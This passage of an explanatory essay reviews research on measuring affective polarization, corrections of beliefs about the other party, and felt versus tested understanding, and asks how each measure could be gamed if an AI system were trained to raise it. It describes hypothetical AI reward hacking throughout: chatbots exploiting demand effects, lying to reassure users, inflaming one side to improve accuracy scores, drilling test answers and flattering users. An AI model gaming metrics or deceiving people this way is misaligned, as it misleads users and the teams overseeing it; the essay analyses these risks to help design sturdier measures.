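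Rating every party takes time, so many surveys ask about only a few. In *Establishing the Construct and Predictive Validity of Brief Measures of Affective Polarization*, Kasper, Schumacher and Bakker (2025) tested this shortcut in 39 countries and found that three to five parties can be enough if they are large and ideologically varied. In the Dutch data, the correlation between a four-party version and the full measure ranged from 0.24 to 0.92, depending on which four they chose.

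A poor choice of parties can even reverse a finding. Across the possible sets of four Dutch parties, the correlation between affective polarization and satisfaction with democracy ranged from −0.23 to 0.27. A team that picked its parties after seeing the results could therefore report either a negative or a positive correlation. Even if the team picked them beforehand, training a system on four parties would not reward it for improving feelings toward the other nine.

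### Answering to please the researcher

A well-chosen question doesn't help if people give the answer they think researchers want. Researchers have worried about these demand effects for decades, and many disguise the purpose of their experiments. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested this concern by telling some participants what the experiment was meant to show.

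They repeated five well-known designs in online surveys with over 12,000 participants. In one, people chose between news stories from outlets friendly or unfriendly to their party. In another, participants read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions emphasized the group's right to free speech. The others measured support for military force, support for restricting welfare, and willingness to interview a job applicant.

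If people want to help the researcher, the treatment should have a larger effect on those who know the hypothesis. Suppose the free-speech article raises support for allowing the rally by 10 points among people who weren't told the hypothesis and by 13 points among people who were. The demand effect is the 3-point difference.

Mummolo and Peterson found no such difference on average. In some versions they told one group to expect a positive effect and another to expect a negative one, with a plausible reason for each, and neither group's answers moved to match. They also offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answering as the researchers hoped. The bonus sometimes shifted answers in that direction, but not on average across the experiments.

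Part of the explanation may be that people don't pay much attention. Without any hint, only 33% could pick the correct hypothesis from a list. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis outright raised the share who picked it by 14 to 19 percentage points, but many people still chose the wrong one after reading it.

This is good evidence that demand effects are usually small when researchers compare a few videos in an online survey. It is much weaker evidence about a system that searches for whatever raises the rating. None of the five experiments measured feelings toward the other party. Mummolo and Peterson also didn't test for social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a person look good, which they distinguish from demand effects. People may well think a warm answer makes them look kinder, whatever the researcher expects.

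In laboratories, demand effects come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give participants in person. Mummolo and Peterson expected online surveys to be more resistant to these effects because nobody is there to give such cues. A chatbot that talks with someone for ten minutes before a survey brings back the personal contact, and it can try out cues on a very large number of people.

Most importantly, an optimizer picks the highest-scoring message, which can have a large demand effect (respondents changing their ratings to be helpful) even if the average message has none. Suppose that across many possible messages, real effects on attitudes and demand effects are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and an SD of 2 thermometer points. A study of a few typical messages would correctly find no demand effect on average. But the best of 1,000 messages would be expected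 to raise ratings by about 9 points, and half of that would be a demand effect.

### Answering to cheer for one's side

People may also give answers that are more partisan than their actual perceptions because it feels good to support their party. Researchers call this expressive responding. For example, a Republican who thinks the economy is doing well may tell a survey that it is terrible because a Democrat is president.

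He may know that he is exaggerating, which researchers call misreporting or "cheerleading". Or the question may make him think of the president's failures and forget that his sister has just found a good job. He then gives an answer he believes at the time, though he might have answered differently with more thought. Researchers call this congenial inference. The difference matters because the same selective thinking could also guide how he votes.

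In *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, the political scientist Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies from 25 articles, covering 242 survey questions, to see how common this is. On average, techniques such as paying people for correct answers reduced the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 25%. Graham found clear cases of deliberate misreporting, but couldn't establish how much of the total it explains. Both explanations suggest that people with stronger party loyalties should exaggerate more, but the data showed little sign of this.

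Some partisan answers that look like exaggeration may be sincere. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reported on another study by Graham, which suggested that party differences in how Americans saw the economy after the 2024 election may have reflected what people actually thought.

All this research is about facts, such as the state of the economy. Researchers can't pay people for a correct thermometer rating, because only the respondent knows which rating is correct. These results therefore don't show that a quarter of the thermometer gap is exaggeration. But a 0 is an easy way to cheer for one's own side, and 40% of partisans gave the other party a 0 in 2020.

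If some of those zeros are exaggerated, a system could raise the average just by getting people to answer more carefully. Suppose 10% of respondents would truthfully rate the other party at 15 but normally put 0, and a chatbot gets them to answer truthfully. The average rises by 1.5 points, although nobody has become less hostile. On a scale with an SD of 20, that increase is about 0.07 SD, more than twice the smallest effect that Stray and colleagues could detect in their feed experiment.

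### The cheapest ways to raise each score

Each measure has at least one shortcut that improves the score without changing attitudes toward opponents. Some have already appeared in surveys and experiments. Others are hypothetical, inferred from how researchers calculate the score.

| Measure | Shortcut | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the other party | Get people to picture someone who rarely talks about politics | Observed: a change of wording raised ratings by 19 degrees (Druckman and colleagues) |
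| Rating of the other party | Hint at the answer that researchers want | Possible: no average effect on other outcomes (Mummolo and Peterson) |
| Rating of the other party | Discourage exaggerated zeros | Possible: observed for factual questions, not for warmth |
| Thermometer gap | Make people cooler toward their own party | Observed in the feed experiment by Stray and colleagues |
| Thermometer gap | Replace an online form with an interviewer | Observed: the gap was 8 to 9 points narrower in person (Tyler and Iyengar) |
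| Trait ratings | Praise opponents for the exact traits on the list | Possible |
| Social-distance items | Get people to imagine a friend or in-law who rarely talks about politics | Observed as a change of wording (Druckman and colleagues) |
| Affective Polarization Scale | Weaken people's moral commitment to their own party | Possible |
| Spread across several parties | Lower people's rating of their favourite party | Possible |

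Druckman and colleagues changed the wording to test its effect, and the ANES began using online surveys for practical reasons. These changes show that the scores can move by large amounts without any change in hostility. None of the observed cases involved a system trained to find such shortcuts, so they don't show how often an optimizer would find them, though it would need only one.

Some shortcuts are easy to block. A team can reward the rating of the other party instead of the gap between the two parties' ratings, and keep the survey method constant. It can also train a system on some traits and test it on others, so that a feed full of hardworking Republican farmers gets no credit unless users also come to see Republicans as more honest. Controlling whom respondents have in mind is harder, because even if a survey specifies a moderate who occasionally talks about politics, respondents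 still have to imagine that person.

Answers that require nothing of the respondent are the hardest to guard against. A Democrat can say in a survey that he would welcome a Republican neighbour when none is about to move in, and he can rate Republicans at 60 without doing anything for them. Economic games, in which a generous answer costs the respondent money, are one attempt to address this.

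## Does correcting beliefs about the other side count as depolarization?

Researchers can check a Democrat's claim that 40% of Republicans are rich, but they can't check whether he feels as cold toward Republicans as his rating of 20 suggests. This makes beliefs about the other side an attractive target, since a system could improve them by telling people the truth. But people may learn the facts and still dislike their opponents as much as before.

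Researchers measure several kinds of belief about the parties. Some survey questions are about who belongs to the other party, such as what percentage of Democrats belong to a union. Others are about perceived polarization, which is how far apart or how extreme people believe the two camps are. A third group is about meta-perceptions, which are beliefs about what the other side thinks, including what it thinks of one's own side. For example, researchers might ask a Democrat how warmly Republicans rate Democrats, or how much Republicans support political violence.

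Researchers score the answers by comparing them with survey data on the people in question. In a survey described in Behavioral Scientist, people rated border policy from 0 (completely closed) to 100 (completely open). Republicans averaged 25 and Democrats 61, but both thought the gap was about twice its actual size. The method for hostility is similar. In an example from *Why partisans feel hated*, a person's party receives an average thermometer rating of 20 from the other party. If that person guesses 5, they have overestimated the other party's dislike by 15 points.

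### A worked example

Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans to estimate what share of each party's supporters belonged to four groups that people associate with that party. The table compares their average guesses with the true shares. Relative error is the error divided by the true share.

| Group | Average guess | True share | Error in points | Relative error |
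|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: Black | 41.9% | 23.9% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Democrats: union members | 39.3% | 10.5% | 28.8 | 274% |
| Democrats: gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7% | 6.3% | 25.4 | 403% |
| Democrats: atheist or agnostic | 28.7% | 8.7% | 20.0 | 230% |
| Republicans: earn over $250,000 | 38.2% | 2.2% | 36.0 | 1,636% |
| Republicans: evangelical | 41.6% | 34.3% | 7.3 | 21% |
| Republicans: Southern | 40.4% | 35.7% | 4.7 | 13% |
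| Republicans: 65 or older | 39.1% | 21.3% | 17.8 | 84% |

The average relative error is 342%, but about 60% of that comes from the question about high earners. A system that taught people only how few Republicans earn over $250,000 would cut the average to 138%, with the other seven beliefs unchanged. Measured in percentage points, the average error would fall only from about 20 to 15. A team that used this kind of score as a target would do better to measure error in percentage points.

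The errors don't seem to be a way of insulting the other side. Even Republicans guessed that 33% of Republicans earn over $250,000. Ahler and Sood paid some people five cents for each answer within five percentage points of the truth, but those people's guesses were no more accurate than the others'. People who followed politics closely did worse on seven of the eight questions, so more political news may not make people more accurate.

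### How people estimate any proportion

Some of the error may have nothing to do with politics. David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis argue that people tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones on any subject, because they shift their guesses toward the middle when they are unsure.

Suppose a person has an accurate sense of a group's size but hedges by reporting the square root of the true odds. The odds that a Republican earns over $250,000 are about 1 to 44. The square root of that is about 1 to 6.7, so this person would say 13% instead of 2.2%. For evangelicals, the person would say 42%, almost exactly what respondents said. Across all eight groups, this rule would produce about three-fifths of the error in percentage points. The square root is only an illustration, and weaker hedging would explain less.

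But hedging doesn't explain everything. Ahler and Sood also asked some people to divide each party into groups whose shares added up to 100%. These people guessed that 12% of Republicans were non-Christian or had no religion (the true figure was 19%) and that 19% earned under $50,000 (the true figure was 41%). Hedging toward the middle should have raised both guesses, but people guessed too low because these groups don't fit the stereotype of a Republican. In another test, people saw each group's share of the whole population before they answered and still overestimated its share of the party.

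A system could exploit hedging by teaching users to guess lower than they are inclined to, which would improve the score on every row of the table without teaching them anything about Democrats or Republicans. Adding questions with large true answers would reveal this, because guesses on those can already be too low. For example, 60% of Democrats were white, but people who had to make the groups add up to 100% guessed 42% on average.

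### Misjudging the average and the variety

It is also unclear whether people exaggerate how extreme the typical opponent is. Surveys usually ask where "the average Republican" stands, and the first Republican who comes to mind may well be an extreme one. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, suspected that this question creates some of the exaggeration. They instead had people place 20 tokens, each standing for one party supporter, along an 11-point scale of opinion on abortion, border control or guns. Their five studies had 9,405 participants.

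In the study with a demographically representative sample, people's estimates of how extreme the other party was were about right on average. Democrats' error about Republicans averaged −0.07 points, and Republicans' error about Democrats averaged 0.02. Individuals were often wrong, but in both directions. The larger mistake was about the spread of opinion within the other party, which people underestimated by more than half. They did the same for their own party.

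In a second study, Dias and colleagues randomly assigned people to the tokens or the usual question. Depending on the issue, people estimated the gap between the parties at 5.7 to 6.4 points with the usual question and 4.8 to 5.2 with tokens. The actual gap was 3.0 to 3.7, so tokens reduced the exaggeration but didn't eliminate it. The sample came from an online labour market, which may be why the result differs from the representative study's. Either way, a team could reduce measured perceived polarization by about a point just by switching to tokens.

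The results also suggest that the perceived variety of the other party's opinions would be a better target than the perceived average. People who thought those opinions were more varied liked the party more and were more comfortable socializing with its supporters, even after Dias and colleagues accounted for how extreme those people thought the party was. But nobody in these studies tried to change this perception, so we don't know whether doing so would make people like the other party more.

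### What corrections change

If false beliefs about the other side cause hostility, correcting them should reduce it. *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2020) supports this idea. The researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and followed a second group of 2,707 over time. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanized each other about equally, but each side thought the other's hostility was about twice as strong as it was. People who felt more hated were also more hostile, but the survey couldn't show which caused the other, since people who dislike their opponents may assume the feeling is mutual.

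Lees and Cikara (2020), in *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, ran seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people in total. Participants overestimated how negatively another group would view their own group's behaviour when the groups were competing, but not when they were cooperating. In US politics, people who overestimated more were also more likely to think the other party was being deliberately obstructive. Telling people that their estimates were wrong made them less suspicious, especially those who had been furthest off. *The general fault in our fault lines* reports a repeat of two of these experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, which also found that participants overestimated and that correcting them helped.

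Those experiments measured what people thought of their opponents' motives. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) measured people's own attitudes. Participants guessed how much the other party supported political violence, then saw their guess beside the real figure. The guesses were 245% to 442% too high, although relative errors look large when the true value is small, as they do for high earners. In one experiment, people who saw the real figure supported violence less than the control group did. In another, they were less willing to take part in it. But the corrections had no effect on affective polarization, so a system rewarded for increasing warmth toward the other party would have received no credit for them.

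Later results are weaker. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information, such as a reminder that opinion polls are uncertain, and such information is hard to avoid outside an experiment. Voelkel and colleagues did find, however, that a correction reduced support for undemocratic practices more than any of the other treatments among the 25 they tested.

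*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* (2024) combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and concluded that the evidence for corrections was weak. In new experiments with 2,846 people, changing beliefs about the other party's make-up, policy views and support for undemocratic practices had no consistent effect on animosity or on support for violence. Some participants saw false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought. According to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), they accepted the figures but became no more hostile. If these beliefs were an important cause of hostility, making them worse should have increased it.

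*An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (2025), a guide from the peacebuilding organization Beyond Conflict, recommends corrections as a promising early tool, although it acknowledges that academic studies may show only short-term effects.

Another option is to correct people's beliefs about their own side. In four studies with 7,082 people, *Partisans Overestimate Their Side's Intolerance* found that Democrats and Republicans both overestimated how much their fellow partisans opposed cross-party friendship and cooperation. Correcting this error made the people with the least accurate beliefs more tolerant. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes similar work by You and Lee, in which correcting people's beliefs about how much their own side disliked the other reduced affective polarization and support for violence. People may be hostile partly because they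 think their fellow partisans expect it.

### Learning a number without changing one's mind

A survey taken just after a correction can't easily show whether people changed their beliefs or only remembered the numbers. In an experiment by Ahler and Sood, people estimated the other party's make-up, saw the correct figures and answered the same questions again at the end of the survey. Their average error fell by 78%, from 27.7 points to 6.1, but their social distance from the other party fell by only 2.5 points on a 100-point scale.

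Another of their experiments suggests that the correct figures may not be what makes people warmer toward the other party. People who saw the figures rated the other party 6.4 points warmer than a control group did. But people who only had to write down their own estimates rated it almost as warmly, and the 1.5-point difference between these two groups could easily be chance. Ahler and Sood think that having to give a number makes people notice how implausible their stereotype is.

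*Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer sign that people had remembered a number without absorbing what it meant. In March 2025, 483 Democrats and Republicans guessed how much the other party supported violence and undemocratic practices. Three groups then saw the true average on a chart: alone, with a bar covering the middle 75% of answers, or with a dot for every respondent. The control group saw only their own guesses.

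Standard tests found no overall difference between the four groups in people's own support for violence or undemocratic practices. A more sensitive analysis found that the average alone reduced both by about 3 points out of 100, while the dots reduced them by about 4 and 6 points. These effects were smaller than those in Druckman's earlier study, which used the same survey data.

After seeing a chart, people recalled the other party's average support for undemocratic practices to within about a point. But when asked what share of its supporters had answered above 50, they guessed 28 percentage points too high, and even those who had seen the dots were far off. Markant and colleagues hadn't asked this question before the correction, so they couldn't tell whether the guesses had improved. Many people had evidently learned the average but still overestimated how many of the party's supporters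 held extreme views.

Some people also rejected the figures. The further off their guesses had been, the less they trusted the data. One Democrat wrote, "I believe the Republicans lied on their surveys." That respondent could still have given the correct average a few minutes later and been scored as fully accurate.

Correcting a false belief can count as depolarization if people accept the correction and it changes how they regard their opponents. A Democrat who stops thinking that the typical Republican wants him hurt has changed in that way, even if he still rates Republicans at 20 on a 100-point feeling thermometer. Correcting only his estimate of how many Republicans are rich would mostly improve his knowledge of their incomes.

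### Rewarding reassurance or accuracy

A team that uses beliefs as a target can reward a system for making people think the other side is less hostile, or for making their beliefs more accurate. At first, both rewards favour telling the truth. Suppose Republicans rate Democrats at 20 on average and a Democrat guesses 5. Telling him the real figure corrects his error and makes him think Republicans are less hostile.

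The two rewards diverge once he knows the truth. If a chatbot then falsely tells him that Republicans rate Democrats at 60, a reward for reassurance goes up again, but a reward for accuracy goes down because his error is now 40 points, more than the 15 he started with. Optimizing for reassurance therefore encourages lying whenever the lie is more comforting than the truth.

A score can also reward reassurance while appearing to reward accuracy. The error score in *Why partisans feel hated* is positive when people overestimate the other side's dislike and negative when they underestimate it. The sign shows the direction of the error, but a system told to minimize the score would keep lowering it past zero, making people underestimate the dislike. The team should use the absolute error for each person. If it averages the guesses first, guesses of 0 and 40 will look perfectly accurate when the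 truth is 20.

False reassurance is harder to detect when it is vague, because users have no figures to check. In *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta perceptions*, Landry, Schooler and colleagues (2022) told people in general terms that partisans exaggerate each other's hostility, without giving results for particular questions. This reduced dehumanization and animosity. The message was based on research, but a chatbot could give the same reassurance about a group that really was hostile.

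True figures can still be used to manipulate people's beliefs. *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions* tested different charts of the same opinion data on immigration. People who saw bar charts with a full vertical axis thought the camps were less polarized than a control group did. Shortening the axis makes the same gap look larger. A system rewarded for reassuring people would choose the most comforting accurate chart, regardless of how well people understood it.

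Accurate information can also be unwelcome. According to *Asymmetric Moral Metaperceptions*, conservatives overestimate how much liberals see them as upholding "individualizing" values, such as care and fairness. If this error were corrected, conservatives would learn that liberals think less of them than they had supposed. A system rewarded for accuracy would have to correct the error, but one rewarded for reassuring people would do better to leave it uncorrected.

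A reward for accuracy prevents false reassurance, but a system can still teach to the test. If every survey has the same ten questions, a chatbot can drill users on those ten answers. Changing the questions each time would make this harder. The questions should cover the range of opinions on the other side as well as the average, since people can learn the average and still misjudge how many opponents hold extreme views.

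### When the other side changes

A person's accuracy score can also change while their belief stays the same, because the other side's feelings have changed. In the data behind *Why partisans feel hated*, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 18.9 in the first survey to 22.2 in the second. If a Republican guessed 10 both times, Democrats becoming friendlier would have increased his error from about 9 points to about 12.

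A platform could therefore improve its accuracy score by making Democrats more hostile. If it filled their feeds with infuriating posts about Republicans until their average rating of Republicans fell to 10, a Republican who had guessed 10 would be exactly right, and the platform would earn a perfect score. To prevent this, a team would have to track actual hostility as well, or score guesses against ratings measured before the system starts running.

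However, fixed values go out of date. In March 2025, Markant and colleagues showed people what 218 Democrats and 174 Republicans had said in June 2022. Since that survey, a Republican administration had taken office and done things that many people saw as threats to democratic norms. Some Democrats cited recent events as a reason to doubt the figures. They may have been wrong about ordinary Republicans, but a survey from 2022 couldn't show whether they were. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* similarly grants that Democrats who saw Republicans storm the Capitol had good reason to suspect that some Republican voters held anti-democratic values.

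If a new survey showed that the other side had become more willing to use violence, an honest system would have to tell people. This would make their beliefs more accurate, but it would probably also make them more afraid. A team that wanted only calmer users would be tempted to keep using the old survey.

Even a recent survey can be wrong in either direction. People who support violence may hide it or not answer surveys, which would make the other side look more peaceful than it is. Careless answers have the opposite effect when real support is rare. If 90% of respondents answer 0 on a 100-point scale of support for violence and the other 10% click at random, the average is 5, even if nobody supports violence. A system rewarded for accuracy, as measured by the survey, would teach users either error as fact.

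## How can mutual understanding be measured?

Understanding people includes knowing their reasons. A Democrat can memorize how Republicans answer every question in a survey and still be unable to explain why anyone would vote Republican. Researchers measure understanding in two ways. Felt understanding is a person's own report of understanding the other side or being understood by it. Tested understanding is how accurately a person states the other side's views, scored against what its members say. A person can have one without the other. For example, a Republican may leave a conversation sure that a Democrat understood him, although the Democrat couldn't repeat any of his reasons.

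### Feeling heard

*Feeling heard*, by Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg, presents a scale of eight statements about a particular conversation, each rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The central statement is "In this conversation, I felt heard by the other(s)". The rest cover whether people could say what they wanted, whether the other person was attentive, empathetic and respectful, and whether the two understood each other. People who gave one of these components a high rating usually gave them all high ratings, so the scale treats feeling heard as a single experience, although the researchers had expected the components to be separate.

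People can also feel that a whole group understands them. *'They just don't understand us'* (Livingstone, Fernández Rodríguez and Rothers, 2019) defines this as the belief that members of another group understand and accept the perspectives of one's own group. Accepting a perspective here means recognizing that people sincerely hold it, even if one disagrees. The paper's scale has 15 statements about how well the other group knows the views, values and identity of one's own group. Eight are negative, so people can't get a high score just by agreeing with everything.

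In a survey of 5,033 people in Scotland, felt understanding (how well people thought the English understood them) predicted trust in the UK better than what they thought of the English or what they believed the English thought of them. With those beliefs held constant, people who scored one SD higher on felt understanding scored 0.63 SD higher on trust. People who felt less understood were also more likely to support Scottish independence. The survey can't show which came first, since people who want to leave the UK may say the English don't understand them to justify leaving. But Livingstone and colleagues also ran an experiment with 190 people on relations between adolescents and adults, and found that people judged the other generation more favourably when it seemed to understand their own.

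Feeling understood therefore seems worth having, but it is easy to give people that feeling without understanding them. When Roos and colleagues asked people why they had felt heard in a conversation, some mentioned follow-up questions or a summary of what they had said. Others mentioned politeness, agreement or getting what they wanted. A chatbot can provide all of this by paraphrasing a user's last message and giving in to what they want.

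Flattery may work even better. *You Get Us, So You Like Us* (Livingstone, Bedford and colleagues) found that feeling understood by another group goes with better relations partly because people infer that the group thinks well of them. A flatterer can express that good opinion without understanding them. Language models already tend to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy), and in a 2026 chatbot experiment people found the depolarizing conversations less satisfying.

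Researchers can also ask people how well they understand others. Questionnaires on empathy usually separate perspective-taking, the effort to see things as someone else does, from empathic concern, which is compassion. But *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) points out that hardly anyone wants to describe themselves as closed-minded, and that people can't easily judge their own ability to set aside their perspective. Even a sincere increase in compassion may not reduce polarization. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) cites research in which empathic concern strengthened bonds within people's own camp and sometimes increased affective polarization.

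### Rephrasing an argument about guns

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment that tested whether AI could make political opponents feel better understood. The researchers recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who didn't for an online chat. In randomly selected pairs, one person got help from the language model GPT-3, which suggested three alternatives to some of that person's messages before they were sent. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. Senders could choose one, edit it or keep their original message. They accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

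After the chats, people rated how far they had "felt heard and understood by my partner" and answered four similar questions. If the sender had received at least one suggestion from GPT-3, the partner's score was 4 percentage points higher than in comparable chats without it. The senders themselves felt no better understood. Partners also became more willing to respect anyone who disagreed with them about guns, by about 2.5 points, or about 6 points in chats long enough for four suggestions. GPT-3 had no detectable effect on anyone's opinion of gun laws. Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no sign that the benefits had lasted.

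The experiment measured only how understood people felt. GPT-3 may have written the sentence that made a partner feel understood, while the sender just clicked on it. Senders may also have learned something from reading a good restatement of their partner's view. To find out, researchers could ask each sender to summarize the partner's position from memory after the chat, and have the partner grade the summary.

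### Guessing a partner's thoughts

Psychologists who study empathic accuracy use a similar test, developed by William Ickes and his colleagues. Two people talk on camera. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Their partner watches the same recording and guesses what they wrote at each stop. Raters give a guess 2 points if it matches what the person wrote, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who earns 12 of the 20 possible points over 10 stops scores 60%.

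Some guesses about a partner's thoughts would be right about almost anyone. In an argument about guns, "she thought I was wrong" will often earn points. Researchers can estimate how many points come from such guesses by scoring the same guesses against the thoughts of a different person who had a similar argument. If the guesses earn 12 points against the partner's thoughts and 9 against the stranger's, only 3 points reflect insight into the partner. Without this correction, a system could raise scores by coaching people to make generic guesses.

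The benchmark also matters. Some researchers who study couples ask one partner how well they understand the other, and count the answer as accurate if it matches how understood the other feels. This compares one feeling with another, so if a chatbot flattered both partners until each felt that they understood the other perfectly and were perfectly understood, both would appear accurate.

### Passing as the other side

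The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder task, the ideological Turing test. In Alan Turing's test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a human. In Caplan's version, people argue for a position they reject, and people who hold it try to spot the impostors.

Suppose Republicans read 100 statements that begin "I'm a Republican because". Republicans wrote 50 of them, and Democrats pretending to be Republicans wrote the other 50. The readers mark each statement as real or fake. The table shows three possible results.

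| Readers | Genuine statements called real | Imitations called real | Correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell them apart | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 50% | 0 |
| Catch most imitations | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 65% | 0.78 |
| Trust almost everyone | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 60% | 0.76 |

Readers who only guess get half the answers right on average, however trusting they are. The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well readers separate genuine statements from imitations. Researchers calculate it by converting the two percentages into positions on a bell curve and subtracting one from the other. A score of zero means readers did no better than chance. Readers believed 70% of the imitations in both the first and third rows, but the Democrats passed only in the first, because readers in the third row believed genuine Republicans even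 more often.

The score for imitations therefore means little without the score for genuine statements. Suppose a team passed any writer who convinced a majority of nine readers. If the readers couldn't tell imitations from genuine statements but called 70% of all statements real, about 90% of writers would pass. A platform could raise its pass rate further by recruiting readers who are more trusting.

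Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they supported a party, and half of them had to pretend to support the party they opposed. Another 746 partisans each judged whether 16 of these statements were genuine, earning more money for correct answers. They did no better than chance, even on statements about their own party. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did.

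Passing a test this short doesn't require deep understanding. One reader of the article commented that nobody could tell who had written the sentence "I am a Republican", and asked why a paragraph should be so different. A statistical model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so they did contain clues that people missed. Other versions of the task have been harder for the imitators. In a 1972 experiment described on Econlib, student "hawks" and "doves" on the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Each group rejected more of the imitations of its own side's views than of the genuine statements.

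Brand and colleagues tested people's knowledge of reasons instead of their ability to fool a reader. They asked 600 people in the UK for three arguments on each side of Brexit, veganism or Covid-19 vaccination. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know who wrote each argument, rated how much they agreed with it on a seven-point scale. The study used two rules to decide whether a rating passed. Under the absolute rule, someone who held the position had to agree or strongly agree with the argument. Under the relative rule, the rating only had to match the average for genuine arguments on that side, rounded to the nearest whole number.

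Vegans' imitations of non-vegans passed 32% of the time by the absolute rule and 71% by the relative one. Non-vegans rated even other non-vegans' arguments at only 4.49 on average. This rounded down to 4, so a rating of "neither agree nor disagree" was enough to pass under the relative rule. If the average had been 4.51, the pass mark would have been 5. A team that used this test as a target would do better to compare the full range of ratings for genuine and imitated arguments, because a tiny change in the average can move the pass mark by a whole point.

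A chatbot could inflate the score by coaching Leave voters in the three reasons that Remain voters give most often. Their arguments would pass, but they might be unable to answer a Remain voter's first question. Having a language model write the whole statement would take even less effort. The 2019 experiment excluded text that was obviously copied from the internet, but it took place before ChatGPT existed. A live conversation with someone from the other side, without outside help, would be harder to fake.

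### Agreeing on a statement

Developers of AI mediators usually measure whether members of a group endorse a common statement, not whether they understand each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) used this measure to test the Habermas Machine, which selects statements by predicted approval, in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, 75 groups of six discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other five compared the mediator's statement with the machine's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

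The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and people tended to rate longer statements differently. But members still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Members could also criticize a statement and have the machine revise it. Three further groups of participants preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into it, so another 245 people wrote criticisms and then judged revisions from two versions of the machine, only one of which received their criticisms. They ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

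These results show that the machine could predict what people would accept, which is a kind of tested understanding on the machine's part. The participants' understanding of one another wasn't tested, because they never had to state one another's views. They rated the statements by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?", so their endorsement doesn't show whether they felt understood by one another.

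People often agree with a statement because it is vague. A group split over gun laws may unanimously endorse "We all want children to be safe" without resolving any of its disagreement. Training a system only on endorsement would reward such sentences. There is some evidence that the Habermas Machine didn't rely on vagueness, because 155 outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators. Researchers could check this directly by showing each statement to a second group with a different mix of opinions on the same question. If the second group endorses the statement just as strongly, it probably captures little of what the first group thought.

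*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics of the system and concludes more generally that endorsement alone is not enough to measure deliberative quality. People must also be able to trace how the system used their contributions and to contest the result. One critic, Volpe, objects to the goal of consensus, arguing that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at it. This objection also matters for depolarization, since opponents can understand each other perfectly and still find no statement they would all endorse.

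### Judges from outside

Third parties can rate a conversation. Scholars of deliberation, for example, count interruptions and judge how rigorous the arguments are and whether the group reached a solution that everyone accepted. These raters have no reason to be swayed by flattery aimed at the participants, but a group can do well on some of their criteria without its members understanding each other. If one member gives up early, the group will have few interruptions and an agreed solution.

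Software can rate far more conversations than people can. Argyle and colleagues used a program that looks for five features of polite writing, including positive emotion, hedges such as "perhaps", and phrases that acknowledge the other person's point. The messages that GPT-3 rephrased contained more of all five. This was a sensible way to check that the suggestions changed the tone, but it would be a poor optimization target, because a system could raise the score by adding "I see what you mean" to every message, even when the sender hadn't understood the other person.

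A language model can judge both meaning and wording, though not always accurately. The Experimental History experiment tested GPT-4 in May 2024, using 48 of the statements and the same instructions given to human readers. GPT-4 called too many of the statements real, even more than people did. Current models may do better, but a model that rates nearly every statement as real will give high marks to nearly any imitation. Before using a model's ratings as a reward, a team should therefore check them against ratings by people from the camp in question.

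Outside raters preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators for clarity, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. A single rating of "quality" could have hidden this, and a system rewarded for that rating might have become clearer without becoming fairer.

### Accuracy without goodwill

A person can pass an ideological Turing test, even one with high stakes, without becoming less hostile to the other side. In 1978, Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, posed as a white supremacist on the telephone and convinced the Ku Klux Klan to admit him. By the end of his investigation, the local chapter wanted him to lead it.

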